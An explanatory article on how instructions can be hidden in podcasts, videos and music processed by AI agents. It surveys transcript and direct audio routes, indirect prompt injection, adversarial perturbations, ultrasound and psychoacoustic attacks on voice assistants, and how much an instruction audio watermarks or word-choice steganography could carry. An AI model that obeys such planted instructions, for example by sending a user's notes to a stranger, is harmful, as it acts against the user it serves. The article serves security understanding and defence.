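# Instructions hidden in podcasts, videos and music processed by AI agents

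## How AI agents take in podcasts, videos and music

AI agents are AI systems that can use tools, such as sending email, downloading files or adding events to a calendar, as well as answer questions. People now give them podcasts to summarise, lectures to turn into notes and songs to identify. Strangers often make these recordings, which is a security problem because they can include prompt injections. A prompt injection is text, sound or images that make a model follow an instruction that neither its user nor its developer gave. In a recording, the instruction might be in plain speech, in a murmur behind the music, or in changes to the sound too slight for a listener to notice.

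The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022 and at first referred to written text. Whether instructions hidden in sound also work depends partly on how the recording gets into the language model. Developers have built more than one way to do this, so two agents asked to "summarise this podcast and put the dates in my calendar" may take in the podcast differently.

### The transcript route

On the transcript route, a speech recogniser turns the sound into text, which a language model then reads. Whisper, which OpenAI released as open-source software in September 2022, is a widely used recogniser. It resamples the recording to 16,000 measurements a second, works through it in 30-second pieces, and converts each piece into a chart of the sound's energy in each of 80 frequency bands, with a new column every hundredth of a second. The network's encoder condenses the chart into lists of numbers,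 and its decoder uses them to write the text, a word or part of a word at a time.

The agent's software then combines the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and the transcript into a prompt, the text that the language model receives. The model writes the summary. For the calendar, it writes a short structured message with the name of the calendar tool, a title, a date and a time, which ordinary software uses to create the event. Nobody has to look at the transcript at any point. Some products do ask for the user's approval before a sensitive step. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) gives completing a purchase as an example, but adding a calendar entry less obviously calls for approval.

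When an agent transcribes audio before passing it to a language model, the transcript keeps the words, usually with timestamps, but loses the speaker's tone, accent and emotion, as well as jingles, laughter and background noise. An instrumental track produces almost no text, though recognisers sometimes write sentences that nobody spoke. Unless a separate program labels the voices, the transcript also doesn't distinguish between the host, the guest and the advertiser. *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* (Aloufi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) calls this design "inherently lossy". Transcription errors can also cause the language model to answer wrongly. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (Billa, 2026) gives the example of a quiz question about a mountie at a subway. The recogniser transcribed "mountie" as "Amante", which removed the only clue to Canada,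 and the language model answered New York instead of Toronto.

Developers keep using the route anyway. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) attributes this to convenience, because the parts are interchangeable and any existing text model can handle the second half.

Reducing audio to text both helps and hurts security. A planted instruction reaches the language model only if the speech recogniser transcribes it as words, which leaves a written record that people can check. But in the transcript, those words are in the same block of text as the user's request, without the voice by which a human listener could tell who was speaking.

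### The direct route

On the direct route, the sound itself goes into an audio-language model, which processes it without a written transcript. Google's Gemini models can work this way. Google's developer documentation for audio gives a rate of 32 tokens per second. A token is the unit a language model reads (in text, a short word or a piece of one). An hour of podcast therefore takes 115,200 tokens, while a transcript of the same hour, at 150 words a minute, is about 9,000 words. The audio tokens keep much of what a transcript leaves out, so Gemini can recognise birdsong and sirens, tell speakers apart and label emotions. However, Google's system compresses the audio and merges all channels into one, so the model can't tell if a voice came only from the left speaker.

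The rest of the request runs as before. The model writes its summary, then the structured message for the calendar tool.

Joining sound to a model that grew up on text takes some engineering, and developers have settled on three designs.

One method converts sound into *discrete tokens*. A tokeniser slices the recording, describes each slice in numbers, and replaces that description with the closest entry in a fixed list of sound units. The developers add these entries to the language model's vocabulary so that speech and text can appear in the same sequence. The matching makes the sound compact and easy for the model to handle, but it loses fine detail because slightly different sounds can be replaced with the same entry.

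*Continuous features* skip the matching. An encoder turns each slice into a list of numbers, and a small additional network, the adapter, converts the list into the kind of numbers the language model uses to represent words. The model receives these numbers among the words of the prompt, but they don't correspond to any particular word.

A *hybrid* model uses both discrete tokens and continuous features. The Kimi Team's *Kimi-Audio Technical Report* (2025) describes an open model that turns each second of audio into 12.5 discrete tokens. Whisper's encoder also processes the audio and produces 50 continuous features a second. An adapter reduces these to 12.5 a second, and the model adds the two streams together at each 80-millisecond step. The team wanted the tokens because they are efficient and tied to meaning, and the features because they carry acoustic detail.

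All three were still in use in mid-2026, according to *Unified Audio Intelligence Without Regressing on Text Intelligence* (2026). *Speech Discrete Tokens or Continuous Features?* (2025) tested two language models of different sizes and found that continuous features outperformed discrete tokens on most tasks, including transcription, translation and emotion recognition. Continuous features were also less affected by noise in the recordings. Discrete tokens were better for recognising phonemes, the individual sounds of speech.

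Aloufi and colleagues argue that this richness makes models less secure, because a model that receives more of the sound can be influenced by it in more ways when interpreting its meaning. This is plausible, but they infer it from how the models are designed. Both models they tested, Qwen2-Audio and Phi-4-Multimodal, use continuous features, so the experiments cannot show whether discrete tokens would have been safer.

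### How different the two routes are

It would be easy to conclude that the direct route is another world. Billa's experiments suggest that it often isn't. They start from a quantity named the acoustic surplus:

ΔI = I(A;Y) − I(T;Y)

Here A is the audio, T is the transcript, Y is the right answer, and I measures how much knowing one thing reveals about another. The surplus is the information about the answer that is in the audio but not in the transcript. It is close to zero for a question about the dates in a podcast, because the dates are in the words, but it may be large for a question about whether the guest was joking. Billa hypothesises that where the surplus is near zero, an audio-language model should behave just like a speech recogniser feeding the same language model, and even make the same mistakes.

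To test this, Billa paired Whisper with the language model used inside each of three open audio-language models, then gave the original and the Whisper version the same questions. Ultravox closely matched its Whisper version. When sorting news stories by topic, the two agreed at 0.93 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. When both were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time. Billa also found the words of the transcript forming in the internal states of Ultravox and Qwen2-Audio, and erasing this internal text showed that the models needed it. Qwen2-Audio, however, agreed with its Whisper version much less, between 0.54 and 0.85 on tasks where the words were enough.

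Noise also affected the routes differently. When a babble of other voices was as loud as the speech, a strong recogniser-based system lost between 0.5 and 4.2 points of accuracy, while the direct-route models lost between 3.9 and 12.7 points on two of the tasks.

These models are small or by now old (the only commercial system was Gemini 2.0 Flash), and the tasks were mostly classification, so the exact numbers are not a reliable guide. The results probably mean that a model that processes audio directly receives a plainly spoken instruction as something close to text. Such a model can also be influenced by parts of the audio other than the words, which a transcript mostly leaves out.

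### A video is several inputs at once

A podcast published as a video has a soundtrack and images, and may also have captions, a description by the uploader and comments that anyone can post. Each can carry an instruction, and which of them reach the model depends on the product. A service that fetches only the captions does not process the audio. An agent that opens the video's web page in a browser may also read the comments, and OpenAI names comments and reviews on web pages as places where an attacker could leave instructions.

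Models process video as a sample of still frames, and the sample can be sparse. *Failures to Surface Harmful Contents in Video Large Language Models* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-minute video from which a model takes 16 evenly spaced frames. The frames are 8 seconds apart, so a 4-second clip can fall between two of them, where the model misses it but a human viewer would see it plainly.

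Sparse frame sampling does not always miss a short clip. A 4-second clip inserted at a random point in that video would fall between sampled frames only about half the time. Yet when Cao and colleagues inserted 4-second clips of violence, crime or pornography into videos and asked five models about the videos, the models did not mention the clips in over 90% of cases. Sparse sampling cannot explain all of these omissions. Cao and colleagues also attribute them to the heavy compression of each frame and to the language model's tendency to let its expectations about text override the picture.

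Google's developer documentation page *Video understanding* describes a default setting that samples one frame per second, processes the soundtrack as a single channel and adds a timestamp every second. At low resolution, each frame uses 66 tokens and each second of audio uses 32, for a total of roughly 100 tokens per second of video. Google warns that fast scenes may lose detail at this sampling rate. Each frame captures only an instant, but the audio tokens cover the whole second, so speech does not fall between samples as a brief image can.

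In *Introducing agentic video understanding with Gemini*, Doshi and Lučić (2026) announced a mode in which the model decides which parts of a video to load, at what speed, and whether as frames, audio or transcript. Google offered it to developers in September 2026 and said it would come to the Gemini app and later to YouTube's "Ask YouTube" feature. For the podcast request, such a model might search the transcript for dates and never load the audio. It could then miss a sentence planted in an unrelated part of the recording. But the model may now use either the audio or the transcript for the same request, and the user has little reason to notice which.

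### Prompt injection, and who the attacker is

Instructions hidden in recordings matter largely because language models don't keep instructions separate from the material they process. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (David C, 2025), by a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, compares this problem with an old attack on databases, in which someone types a command into a form field and the database runs it. Programmers learned to stop that attack because a database can treat what goes into a field strictly as data. A language model takes in one sequence of tokens and predicts the next one. Developers can train it to give some parts of the sequence more weight, or mark which parts are outside material, but the model has no built-in separation between instructions and data.

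David C gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score CVs, one of which contains a hidden instruction to approve it. The candidate who hid the instruction had no access to the recruiter's system, only to the CV that would be entered into it. This is *indirect* prompt injection, in which a third party plants an instruction in content that the model processes. In *direct* prompt injection, the attacker types or speaks to the model.

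Jailbreaking differs from prompt injection, although people often use the terms interchangeably. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and tries to get an answer that the model's safety training should prevent. In *Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing*, the software developer Simon Willison (2024) says that jailbreaks target the safety filters within the model, while prompt injection targets an application that joins trusted instructions to untrusted text. *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead counts jailbreaks as a form of direct injection. Under either classification, an experiment in which the researcher plays a user and speaks a forbidden request is weak evidence about podcasts, because a podcast's maker can't make requests as the user.

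Indirect injections also differ from jailbreaks in the harm they cause. A successful jailbreak produces something the model should have refused, but Chen and colleagues note that a response to an indirect injection can comply with every safety policy and still hurt the user. For example, agents normally send emails, but an injection may lead one to send the user's notes to a stranger. OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* describes an attack as combining a source, which is a way to influence the system, with a sink, which is a capability that becomes dangerous if misused. In the podcast request, the episode is the source and the calendar tool is the sink, which is fairly harmless unless the same agent also has access to the user's email.

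The attacker considered here is a third party who controls only the recording. As Chen and colleagues explain, this attacker cannot see or change what the user types or says, and so has to plant something that works whatever the user requests, from a summary to a translation. Sound makes defense harder because a user may speak the request aloud, and then the request and the recording arrive through the same channel. Chen and colleagues also assume that the attacker has full access to the model, meaning they have its weights and can use them to compute how each change to the sound alters the output. Many real attackers who control a recording would not have this access.

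An AI agent can receive hidden instructions when a user uploads or links to a recording that someone has tampered with. A participant in an online meeting can also play such a recording into the call while an AI assistant takes notes. An agent that runs on the user's own machine may collect media by itself from web pages and chat messages, so the user may not know that the recording exists.

### Three meanings of "hidden"

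People who write about hidden instructions in audio can mean quite different things by "hidden", and evidence for one is not evidence for another.

The instruction may be *inaudible*. It is usually hidden with a perturbation, a small change to the recording computed so that a model responds to it while people notice little or nothing. The changes that Chen and colleagues made sound like reverberation, so a careful listener might hear an echo and attribute it to the room. If the agent works from a transcript, the change has to appear there as words, and a user who compared the transcript with the recording would find a sentence that nobody seems to speak. If the model processes the audio directly, the change leaves no such trace unless someone asks the model for a transcript.

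A hidden instruction may be *audible but not understood*. A listener hears hiss, garbled speech or a language she does not know, and keeps listening. Whether the instruction stays hidden depends as much on the audience as on the signal, since a sentence in Polish is hidden only from people who don't know Polish.

An instruction may also be understandable but never heard, because the user reads only the summary. Cao and colleagues describe a "watch-and-read" habit, in which people skim a video and trust the generated text to tell them what was in it. In their experiments, the danger was that the model missed what a person could see, whereas with a planted instruction the model takes in a sentence from the fortieth minute that the user will never get to. An attacker needs no acoustic skill or knowledge of the model to do this, and one demonstration did it with the transcript of a YouTube video.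 A filter that looks for strange signals would find nothing, because the recording contains only someone talking.

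## What steganography and audio watermarks can carry

Steganography hides a message in something ordinary, such as a song, so that only someone with the right decoder can find it. An audio watermark is a hidden mark in a recording that a matching detector can read, and it usually shows where the recording came from. Both add data to sound without listeners noticing, so they seem like an obvious way to hide instructions for an AI agent.

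People use steganography to hide the existence of a message. Companies that watermark AI-generated media, by contrast, often say publicly that they do so, as Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025) note in *SynthID-Image*, an account of Google's image watermark. These companies need a mark that still works after strangers have compressed, trimmed and reposted the file.

### How the main methods hide data

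Every method trades capacity (the number of bits the recording can hold) against sound quality and robustness (how well the data survives later changes to the file). *MelShield* (2026), a paper on watermarking synthetic speech, explains that a larger payload usually requires a stronger change to the sound. Listeners may notice the change, or the detector may make more mistakes after someone edits the file. Gowal and colleagues point out that a large, robust watermark would be trivial to make if it didn't have to be hidden. For example, a voice reading a serial number over the music would survive almost any edit.

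Replacing the *least significant bits* of a recording offers the most capacity. A digital recording is a long list of numbers, often of 16 bits each, and changing the last bit moves a number by one step out of 65,536. In *Combining Self-Embedding Audio Watermarking with Ultra-Low-Bitrate Neural Codecs*, Özer, Wang and colleagues (2026) replaced one, two or four bits of every number in speech recorded at 16,000 numbers a second, which made room for 16,000, 32,000 or 64,000 hidden bits a second. They hid many copies of a compressed version of the speech in the recording itself, so that software could restore passages altered later. They recovered the hidden version without any bit errors even after replacing, deleting or inserting words.

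However, they tested this without compression or added noise. The last bits are the first to be lost when software recalculates the numbers, as it does when it makes an MP3 or changes the sampling rate. *An Improved Phase Coding Audio Steganography Algorithm* (2024) describes the method as having the highest raw capacity and the least robustness.

*Echo hiding* encodes data in the details of added echoes that listeners are unlikely to perceive. *Spread spectrum* distributes the message across a wide range of frequencies so that damage to one part of the range doesn't destroy it, but this reduces capacity. *AAG-Stega* (2018) listed both as standard methods and described an "irreconcilable contradiction" between concealment and capacity in all methods that modify an existing recording.

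Most recent watermarks use *neural encoders*. A well-known one is AudioSeal, which San Roman, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Proactive Detection of Voice Cloning with Localized Watermarking*. They trained two neural networks together. The generator takes in a recording and produces a faint sound to add to it, and the detector estimates whether the watermark is present at each point in a recording. During training, the researchers filtered the marked sound, added noise to it, changed its speed or cut pieces out before the detector received it, so the networks learned to use marks that survive these changes. They also penalised the generator for audible changes, allowing for the fact that a louder sound can hide a faint one at the same pitch.

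AudioSeal can embed a 16-bit message. Its watermark generator repeats the message throughout the recording, and the detector averages its readings to recover it. San Roman and colleagues intended the message to identify which version of a speech generator had made a clip.

### What survives compression and re-recording

An audio watermark can survive ordinary compression. San Roman and colleagues tested AudioSeal on 10,000 marked and 10,000 unmarked ten-second clips. The detector told the two groups apart perfectly after compression to MP3 or AAC, the formats in which most podcasts and music reach listeners. Its accuracy was 91% after they added white noise, but only 61%, compared with 50% for guessing, after a filter removed the low frequencies.

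Watermarks have performed worse in independent tests. In *SoK*, a review of the field, Wen, Innuganti and colleagues (2025) rebuilt nine watermarking methods and tested them against 22 kinds of distortion in 109 configurations. No method survived all of them. Even a pitch shift slight enough to keep the sound quality high left every method with less than 60% of bits correct, where chance is 50%. Voice conversion, in which an AI model re-speaks the same words in another voice, reduced recovery to about chance.

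Wen and colleagues also played marked recordings through a loudspeaker and recorded them again. At half a metre, only two of the nine methods, WavMark and Timbre, kept most of their bits. At 2.5 and 5 metres, most methods fell below 60%. The test used only five recordings per method, so the figures are rough, but the drop is large. If someone plays a marked clip aloud in a meeting, the watermark will often be unreadable by the time it reaches an AI assistant's microphone.

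Much of the work published in 2026 is about neural codecs. A neural codec uses one network to compress sound into a short series of codes and another to rebuild the sound from them. The rebuilt audio sounds much like the original but may lack faint details. *Latent Audio Watermarking for Robustness to Neural Codec Resynthesis* (2026) tested two watermarking methods, AudioSeal and WavMark, on several codecs. Both kinds of mark survived MP3 and AAC almost untouched. After a neural codec called DAC, the AudioSeal detector found between 55% and 91% of the marks, depending on the codec's setting, and the WavMark detector found none. Neither detector found any marks after TiCodec, another neural codec. The paper's own method, DeltaMark, did better on DAC, with at least 96% of marks detected, but recovered the full message only 57% to 76% of the time. That difference would matter to anyone trying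 to send text, because a detector can find a mark and still misread its message.

Results for the same watermark can differ widely. San Roman and colleagues reported 98% accuracy for AudioSeal after compression with the neural codec EnCodec. *CRAW* (2026) gives it 0.15 after EnCodec, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Some of the gap may come from the scoring, because San Roman and colleagues picked the detection threshold that gave the best accuracy for each kind of edit. In practice, that requires knowing how the file was edited.

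Newer methods train the watermark directly against neural codecs. *Cross-Codec Robustness in Speech Watermarking* (2026) found that training with either of two very efficient codecs, Mimi and SNAC, also helped against many codecs not used in training. However, training with one of the two did not protect against the other. *NeuMark* (2026), which tested another new method, found that speed changes remained difficult for every watermark it compared.

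*Investigating Codec-Internal Latent Audio Watermarking for Neural Codec Robustness* (2026) notes that developers also use the codes from neural codecs as tokens in audio-language models, and that this kind of conversion can severely disrupt watermarks. A model that takes in sound as discrete tokens may therefore lose much of a watermark before its language processing begins. This is an inference from tests on rebuilt sound, which did not measure what remains in the tokens.

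### How much of an instruction would fit

The harmless request "Put the dates in my calendar" has 28 characters, counting spaces. Computers commonly store a plain English character in 8 bits, so the request needs 224 bits. AudioSeal's 16 bits would hold only its first two letters.

A more compact encoding would number every token in a language model's vocabulary and send the numbers. *LLMs can hide text in other text of the same length* (Norelli and Bronstein, 2025) puts a typical vocabulary at 100,000 tokens. Each token then takes log₂(100,000) ≈ 16.6 bits, and the request, at about six tokens, takes roughly 100 bits. AudioSeal's message is still slightly too short to carry one token.

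| Method | Published payload | Plain characters it could hold | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timbre | 10 bits | 1 | Wen and colleagues |
| AudioSeal | 16 bits | 2 | San Roman and colleagues |
| WavMark | 22 bits a second | fewer than 3 a second | San Roman and colleagues |
| GAMW | 100 bits | 12 | *GAMW* (2026) |
| RobustDNN | 512 bits | 64 | Wen and colleagues |
| Least significant bits, one per number | 16,000 bits a second | 2,000 a second | Özer and colleagues |

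The results for larger payloads have caveats. *GAMW*, which adds a watermark to the output of speech generators, raised its payload from 16 to 100 bits and still read more than 99% of the bits correctly, with a small loss of sound quality. But that test used audio that nobody had compressed or edited. Wen and colleagues describe RobustDNN, which has room for the whole request, as prone to false positives and vulnerable to changes in timing. *Google SynthID*, Google DeepMind's product page for its watermark, gives no payload figure for audio, so SynthID can't be compared here.

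An instruction can still fit within these limits, so capacity isn't the main obstacle to hiding one. WavMark hides 32 bits in each second of sound and uses 10 of them to mark where the message starts, which leaves 22. If every second held different data, the calendar request would take about 11 seconds, and an hour-long podcast would have room for nearly 10,000 characters. Watermark designers usually repeat one short message instead, so that a copy survives if someone cuts the recording. A short code can also stand for something longer if the software that reads it has a list of meanings, as when an AudioSeal code identifies a version of a speech generator.

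### Why a watermark needs a decoder

The main obstacle is that a language model isn't trained to decode the payload. AudioSeal's detector recognises the mark because the researchers trained the detector and generator together. The mark is faint noise to other software. San Roman and colleagues recommend keeping a detector's weights secret, since anyone who has them can work out how to remove the watermark. If a company follows that advice, outside AI systems won't be able to read its marks.

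*LambdaMark* (2026) provides some direct evidence about the transcript route. It tested Whisper models of several sizes on speech marked with either its own watermark or AudioSeal, and the transcripts stayed close to the original words in both cases. Whisper did not turn the watermarks into sentences, so a language model reading the transcript would not receive a message hidden in them.

A perturbation, such as those of Chen and colleagues, needs no decoder because the target model itself responds to it. Watermarks and perturbations are easy to confuse because both can leave a recording sounding normal. But one can't tell from a watermark's survival through MP3 compression whether a model would obey a perturbation, or from a successful perturbation whether models can read watermarks.

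A search of preprints in December 2026 found no test in which an audio-language model read a watermark or steganographic message in a recording and followed it as an instruction. Such a test may exist elsewhere, and the lack of one doesn't prove that the attack would fail.

The closest test of whether models can read hidden messages unaided used written text. *Security and Detectability Analysis of Unicode Text Watermarking Methods* (2025) tested six language models on passages with a secret message hidden in their characters by ten methods. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro identified every marked passage. None of the six extracted the complete message, though Gemini 2.5 Pro recovered part of it in two cases. Those models are old, and current ones would probably do better. Text is also easier than audio, because the model receives the altered characters themselves, while an audio model receives a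 compressed description of the sound. A hidden message can cause harm only if the model both reads it and treats it as an instruction.

A watermark or hidden message could affect an agent if a tool decoded it and passed the text to the agent. This would then be ordinary prompt injection, delivered through a recording. An agent that can run code might decode the message itself with a publicly available decoder, but it would need a reason to look for hidden data in a podcast.

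Sinha and Chavan (2026), in *Hiding in Plain Floats*, tested something close to this condition, though not with sound recordings. They hid text in the numerical settings of computer-generated assets, and a trusted program decoded it into a report for a language model to summarise. With no defence in place, three commercial models repeated the hidden text in 94% of trials, and filters that searched for suspicious text missed it. The text consisted of false statements rather than commands, and the researchers counted a trial as a success even if the model quoted the text but refused to go along with it. In a further check, the models' behaviour depended on what the report contained, not on how the data had been hidden, which fits the view that the decoding step creates the danger.

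Some assistants already have a watermark detector. According to Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio*, a user of the Gemini app can upload a recording of up to an hour and ask whether Google's AI made it. Gemini then checks for SynthID and reports whether it found the watermark or the result is unclear. Google's announcement of the feature adds that Gemini can also identify which part of a video's soundtrack contains the watermark. These results cannot contain an attacker's message, so someone who forged the watermark might make Gemini give a wrong answer about where a recording came from, but could not use it to ask Gemini to send an email.

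The same Gemini feature summarises Content Credentials, which are signed records of a file's origin and editing history, attached as metadata rather than hidden in the sound. They are closer to the risky arrangement than SynthID is, because the assistant receives descriptive information that came with the file. The signature shows which company supplied the information, and Google warns that Gemini may not trust credentials from products outside an approved list.

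### Messages in the choice of words

Transcribing audio discards faint echoes and altered bits but keeps the words. *Steganography Beyond Space-Time with Chain of Multimodal AI* (Chang and Echizen, 2025) describes a system that hides messages in those words. The system transcribes a video and has a language model paraphrase the transcript. A secret key selects half of the model's vocabulary, and the system nudges the model towards those words. Other programs then speak the new text in a copy of the original voice and adjust the speaker's lips to match.

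To read the message, the receiver transcribes the video and counts how many of its *n* tokens belong to the secret half. In text that nobody has steered, about half of them should. The probability of finding more than *t* by chance is

P(X > t) = 1 − Σᵢ₌₀ᵗ C(n, i) · 0.5ⁿ

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose *i* tokens out of *n*. In a passage of 50 tokens, for example, chance would produce 35 or more from the secret half only about once in 300 passages. For a longer message, the sender and receiver share many keys, each standing for a different message, and the receiver picks the key whose count is least likely to be an accident.

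When Chang and Echizen replaced the voice in a nine-second speech with cloned voices, the accuracy of WavMark, which hides a watermark in the sound, fell to 71%. Their own mark stayed at 100%, but it carried only one bit. In a separate test on passages of about 50 words from *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, they hid up to 7 bits per passage with no more than 9% of bits wrong. At 10 bits, the error rate reached 31%.

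At 7 bits per passage, the 224-bit calendar request would need 32 passages, or 1,600 words, which take nearly 11 minutes to speak at 150 words a minute. Some characters would probably still come out wrong. The paraphrasing is also not always faithful. One speaker predicted robots like those of science fiction within "10 or 15 years", and the paraphrase left out the timeframe.

Words can hold far more than this if the receiver has the exact text. Norelli and Bronstein hid one passage inside another of the same length, using an open model small enough to run on a laptop. Their method records how highly the model ranked each token of the secret text when predicting the next token, then writes a new text whose tokens have the same ranks. Recovering the secret text requires the same model and the secret prompt that steered the new text. They tested the method on writing, and it would probably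 be much less reliable in speech, since one misheard word changes the model's predictions for everything after it.

An agent that lacks the key can't read an instruction hidden by either method. One of Norelli and Bronstein's examples hides an attack on Julius Caesar's rule in a recipe for roast boar. An agent asked to summarise that text would see only the recipe.

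## Experiments on older speech recognisers and voice assistants

Researchers began hiding commands in sound years before language models could process audio. From about 2015 they targeted voice assistants, such as Siri and Alexa, and the speech recognisers inside them. At the time, these assistants waited for a wake word, turned the next few seconds of speech into text, and matched the text to predefined actions. They were not built to summarise recordings such as podcasts, so they treated whatever they picked up after the wake word as a command.

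### Garbled speech

In *Cocaine Noodles* (2015), Vaidya, Zhang and colleagues asked whether a phone could recognise a command that its owner could not. The title is a phrase that Google Now, Google's assistant at the time, often mistook for its wake phrase. A speech recogniser relies on a limited set of measurements of the sound. The researchers kept roughly the information those measurements capture, lost much of the rest, and rebuilt the command as an electronic-sounding noise.

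The researchers played the recordings to a Samsung Galaxy S4 from loudspeakers about 30 cm away. The commands woke the assistant, called a number, sent a text and opened two websites. Every selected recording worked, but two of the researchers had listened to around 500 candidates each and picked 105, and the team then favoured those that paid listeners found hard to understand. The experiment therefore proves that such recordings exist, but not how often a first attempt would succeed.

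Online listeners wrote down what they heard, with unlimited replays and a bonus for accuracy. More than 95% got the ordinary wake phrase exactly right. Most could not identify the garbled version, which one listener wrote down as "cookie coo coo". They did better with the longer commands, and more of them recognised the name "Facebook" than the name of a less popular website, probably because they could guess "Facebook" from a fragment.

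Everyone could hear the noise, though. Vaidya and colleagues expected people to ignore it, as they ignore other stray electronic sounds in an office.

*Hidden Voice Commands* (2016), by Carlini, Mishra and colleagues, developed the idea for two kinds of attacker. One had full access to the recogniser, and the other could only send it sounds and observe the result. In *CommanderSong* (2018), Yuan, Chen and colleagues pointed out that the method without full access needed a lot of human listening, and that the full-access method targeted a type of recogniser that neural networks had mostly replaced.

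### Ultrasound

Vaidya and colleagues had not tried to make commands completely inaudible, because recognisers filter out frequencies beyond those of speech. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *DolphinAttack*, got around the filter by exploiting an imperfection in microphones. Ideally, a microphone's electrical output is proportional to the incoming sound, *s*. A real one also responds slightly to the square of the sound:

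output = A·s + B·s²

A and B depend on the microphone. Squaring a mixture of two tones creates new tones at the sum and the difference of their frequencies, because 2 cos *a* cos *b* = cos(*a* − *b*) + cos(*a* + *b*). Tones at 30,000 and 32,000 Hz, both too high for people to hear, therefore produce a 2,000 Hz tone inside the microphone that was not in the air. The device's filter removes the high tones and keeps the low one, and the same effect can produce a voice.

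Zhang and colleagues demonstrated this on seven recognisers, including Siri, Google Now and Alexa, across 16 device models. They started a FaceTime call on an iPhone and manipulated an Audi's navigation system. Each kind of attack worked on at least one recogniser, but not necessarily on all of them.

The attacker had to be close to the device. *Privacy-preserving and Privacy-attacking Approaches for Speech and Audio* (2023) gives DolphinAttack's longest range as about 175 cm. In *Inaudible Voice Commands* (2017), Song and Mittal's attack succeeded every time against an Android phone at 3 metres and 80% of the time against an Amazon Echo at 2 metres. Later work with an array of ultrasonic speakers reached 7.6 metres, according to *Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses* (2019).

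The microphone mattered as well as the distance. Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding*, note that a signal tailored to one microphone may produce a different result on another. Yuan and colleagues write that a microphone that suppresses ultrasound, like the iPhone 6 Plus's, can defeat the attack.

*Near-Ultrasound Inaudible Trojan (NUIT)*, by Xia, Chen and Xu, describes earlier inaudible attacks as requiring the attacker to be nearby, and earlier attacks sent from a distance as audible. Their 2023 attack used sound between 16 and 20 kHz, near the top of human hearing, which an ordinary loudspeaker can play, so the victim's own phone, television or laptop could deliver the command. *Researchers reveal inaudible cyber-attacks on voice assistant devices*, from the University of Texas at San Antonio,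 names YouTube videos and Zoom calls as possible channels. The team tested 17 devices. Siri responded only to an imitation of its owner's voice, while the other assistants accepted any voice, even a robotic one. Earphones were a simple protection, because their sound is too faint to reach the microphone.

Most ultrasound can't get into an ordinary media file. A digital recording can represent frequencies only up to half its sampling rate, so one made at the usual 44,100 samples a second stops at about 22 kHz, as Zhang and colleagues explain. Whisper uses 16,000 samples a second, which limits it to 8 kHz and excludes near-ultrasound too. Streaming formats may remove some of these high frequencies before the audio reaches Whisper. MP3 saves space by discarding sounds people can't hear, as Schönherr and colleagues describe. How much it discards at the top of the range depends on the encoder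 and its settings.

A more basic obstacle to ultrasonic attacks is that they need a microphone to turn the high tones into a voice, and an agent that downloads a podcast doesn't use one. Ultrasound is therefore mainly a danger to assistants that listen to a room.

### Perturbed recordings

In *Audio Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2018) worked with audio files from the start. They looked for a quiet change to a recording that would make a speech recogniser transcribe it as a false sentence they had chosen. They had full access to DeepSpeech, Mozilla's open recogniser. They chose ten false sentences for each of 100 recordings and succeeded every time. On average, the change was 31 decibels quieter than the recording, or about one thirty-fifth of its peak amplitude. They compare this to the difference between the background noise of a quiet room and a person talking.

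The method also made five-second classical clips with no speech in them transcribe as sentences, though this took a louder change, at about a tenth of the music's amplitude. It could also make real speech transcribe as nothing. At its densest, it produced 50 characters of false text per second of sound. At that rate, the 28-character calendar request would take little more than half a second, compared with about 11 seconds in a WavMark watermark, and the recogniser itself would decode it.

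These recordings stopped working if a little random noise was added or if they were played through a loudspeaker. Carlini and Wagner could make versions that survived MP3 compression, but only by making the change to the audio about 15 decibels louder, more than five times the amplitude.

Other researchers tried to make the changes harder to hear by using *psychoacoustic masking*. A loud sound makes fainter sounds at nearby frequencies inaudible. MP3 encoders use this to decide what to throw away, and Schönherr and colleagues used it to decide where to add something. Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, state the aim as a condition on every frequency *k* in every short stretch of the recording:

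p_δ(k) ≤ θₓ(k)

Here p_δ is the level of the added sound, and θₓ is the level below which the original recording masks it. The added sound can be fairly strong and still meet this condition if the recording is loud where the sound is added.

Schönherr and colleagues tested Kaldi, an open recogniser that they believe Amazon's Echo also used, judging by its firmware. Their hidden commands worked in up to 98% of cases. They also asked 22 people to transcribe recordings through headphones in a soundproofed room. The listeners got 12.6% of the words wrong whether or not a recording contained a hidden command, and nobody made out the hidden text. In a separate test, people who compared versions side by side usually rated the original higher.

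The researchers also tried MP3 encoding as a defence. It garbled the hidden sentence but did not restore the original words. This is roughly what one would expect, because MP3 encoding discards masked sound and so removes part of a change hidden in it.

Qin and colleagues' attack on Lingvo, a neural speech recogniser, succeeded with all 1,000 recordings they altered. When asked whether a clip contained background noise, listeners said yes for 23% of the altered clips and 19% of the unaltered ones, a difference that could be due to chance. They said yes for 66% of clips made with Carlini and Wagner's method.

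Qin and colleagues then simulated playing the clips aloud in rooms of various sizes, and the success rate fell to zero. They computed a sturdier version across many simulated rooms. It worked about half the time in simulation, but listeners now heard noise in 83% of the clips, and it still did not fully work through a real loudspeaker. *Imperio* (2019) also used simulated room echoes to compute recordings meant to work through a real loudspeaker.

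### Commands carried by songs

Yuan and colleagues chose songs because people play them everywhere and a command is harder to notice inside one. They hid 12 commands in 26 songs, producing over 200 altered recordings, and Kaldi transcribed the commands correctly from all of them. They then played louder versions of two commands in a meeting room, 1.5 metres from an iPhone that recorded the sound for Kaldi. Kaldi transcribed between 60% and 96% of the words correctly, depending on the command and the loudspeaker.

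The versions for loudspeakers were more robust but needed much stronger added sound, which had roughly 70% of the song's power, compared with at most about 4% in the versions for direct input.

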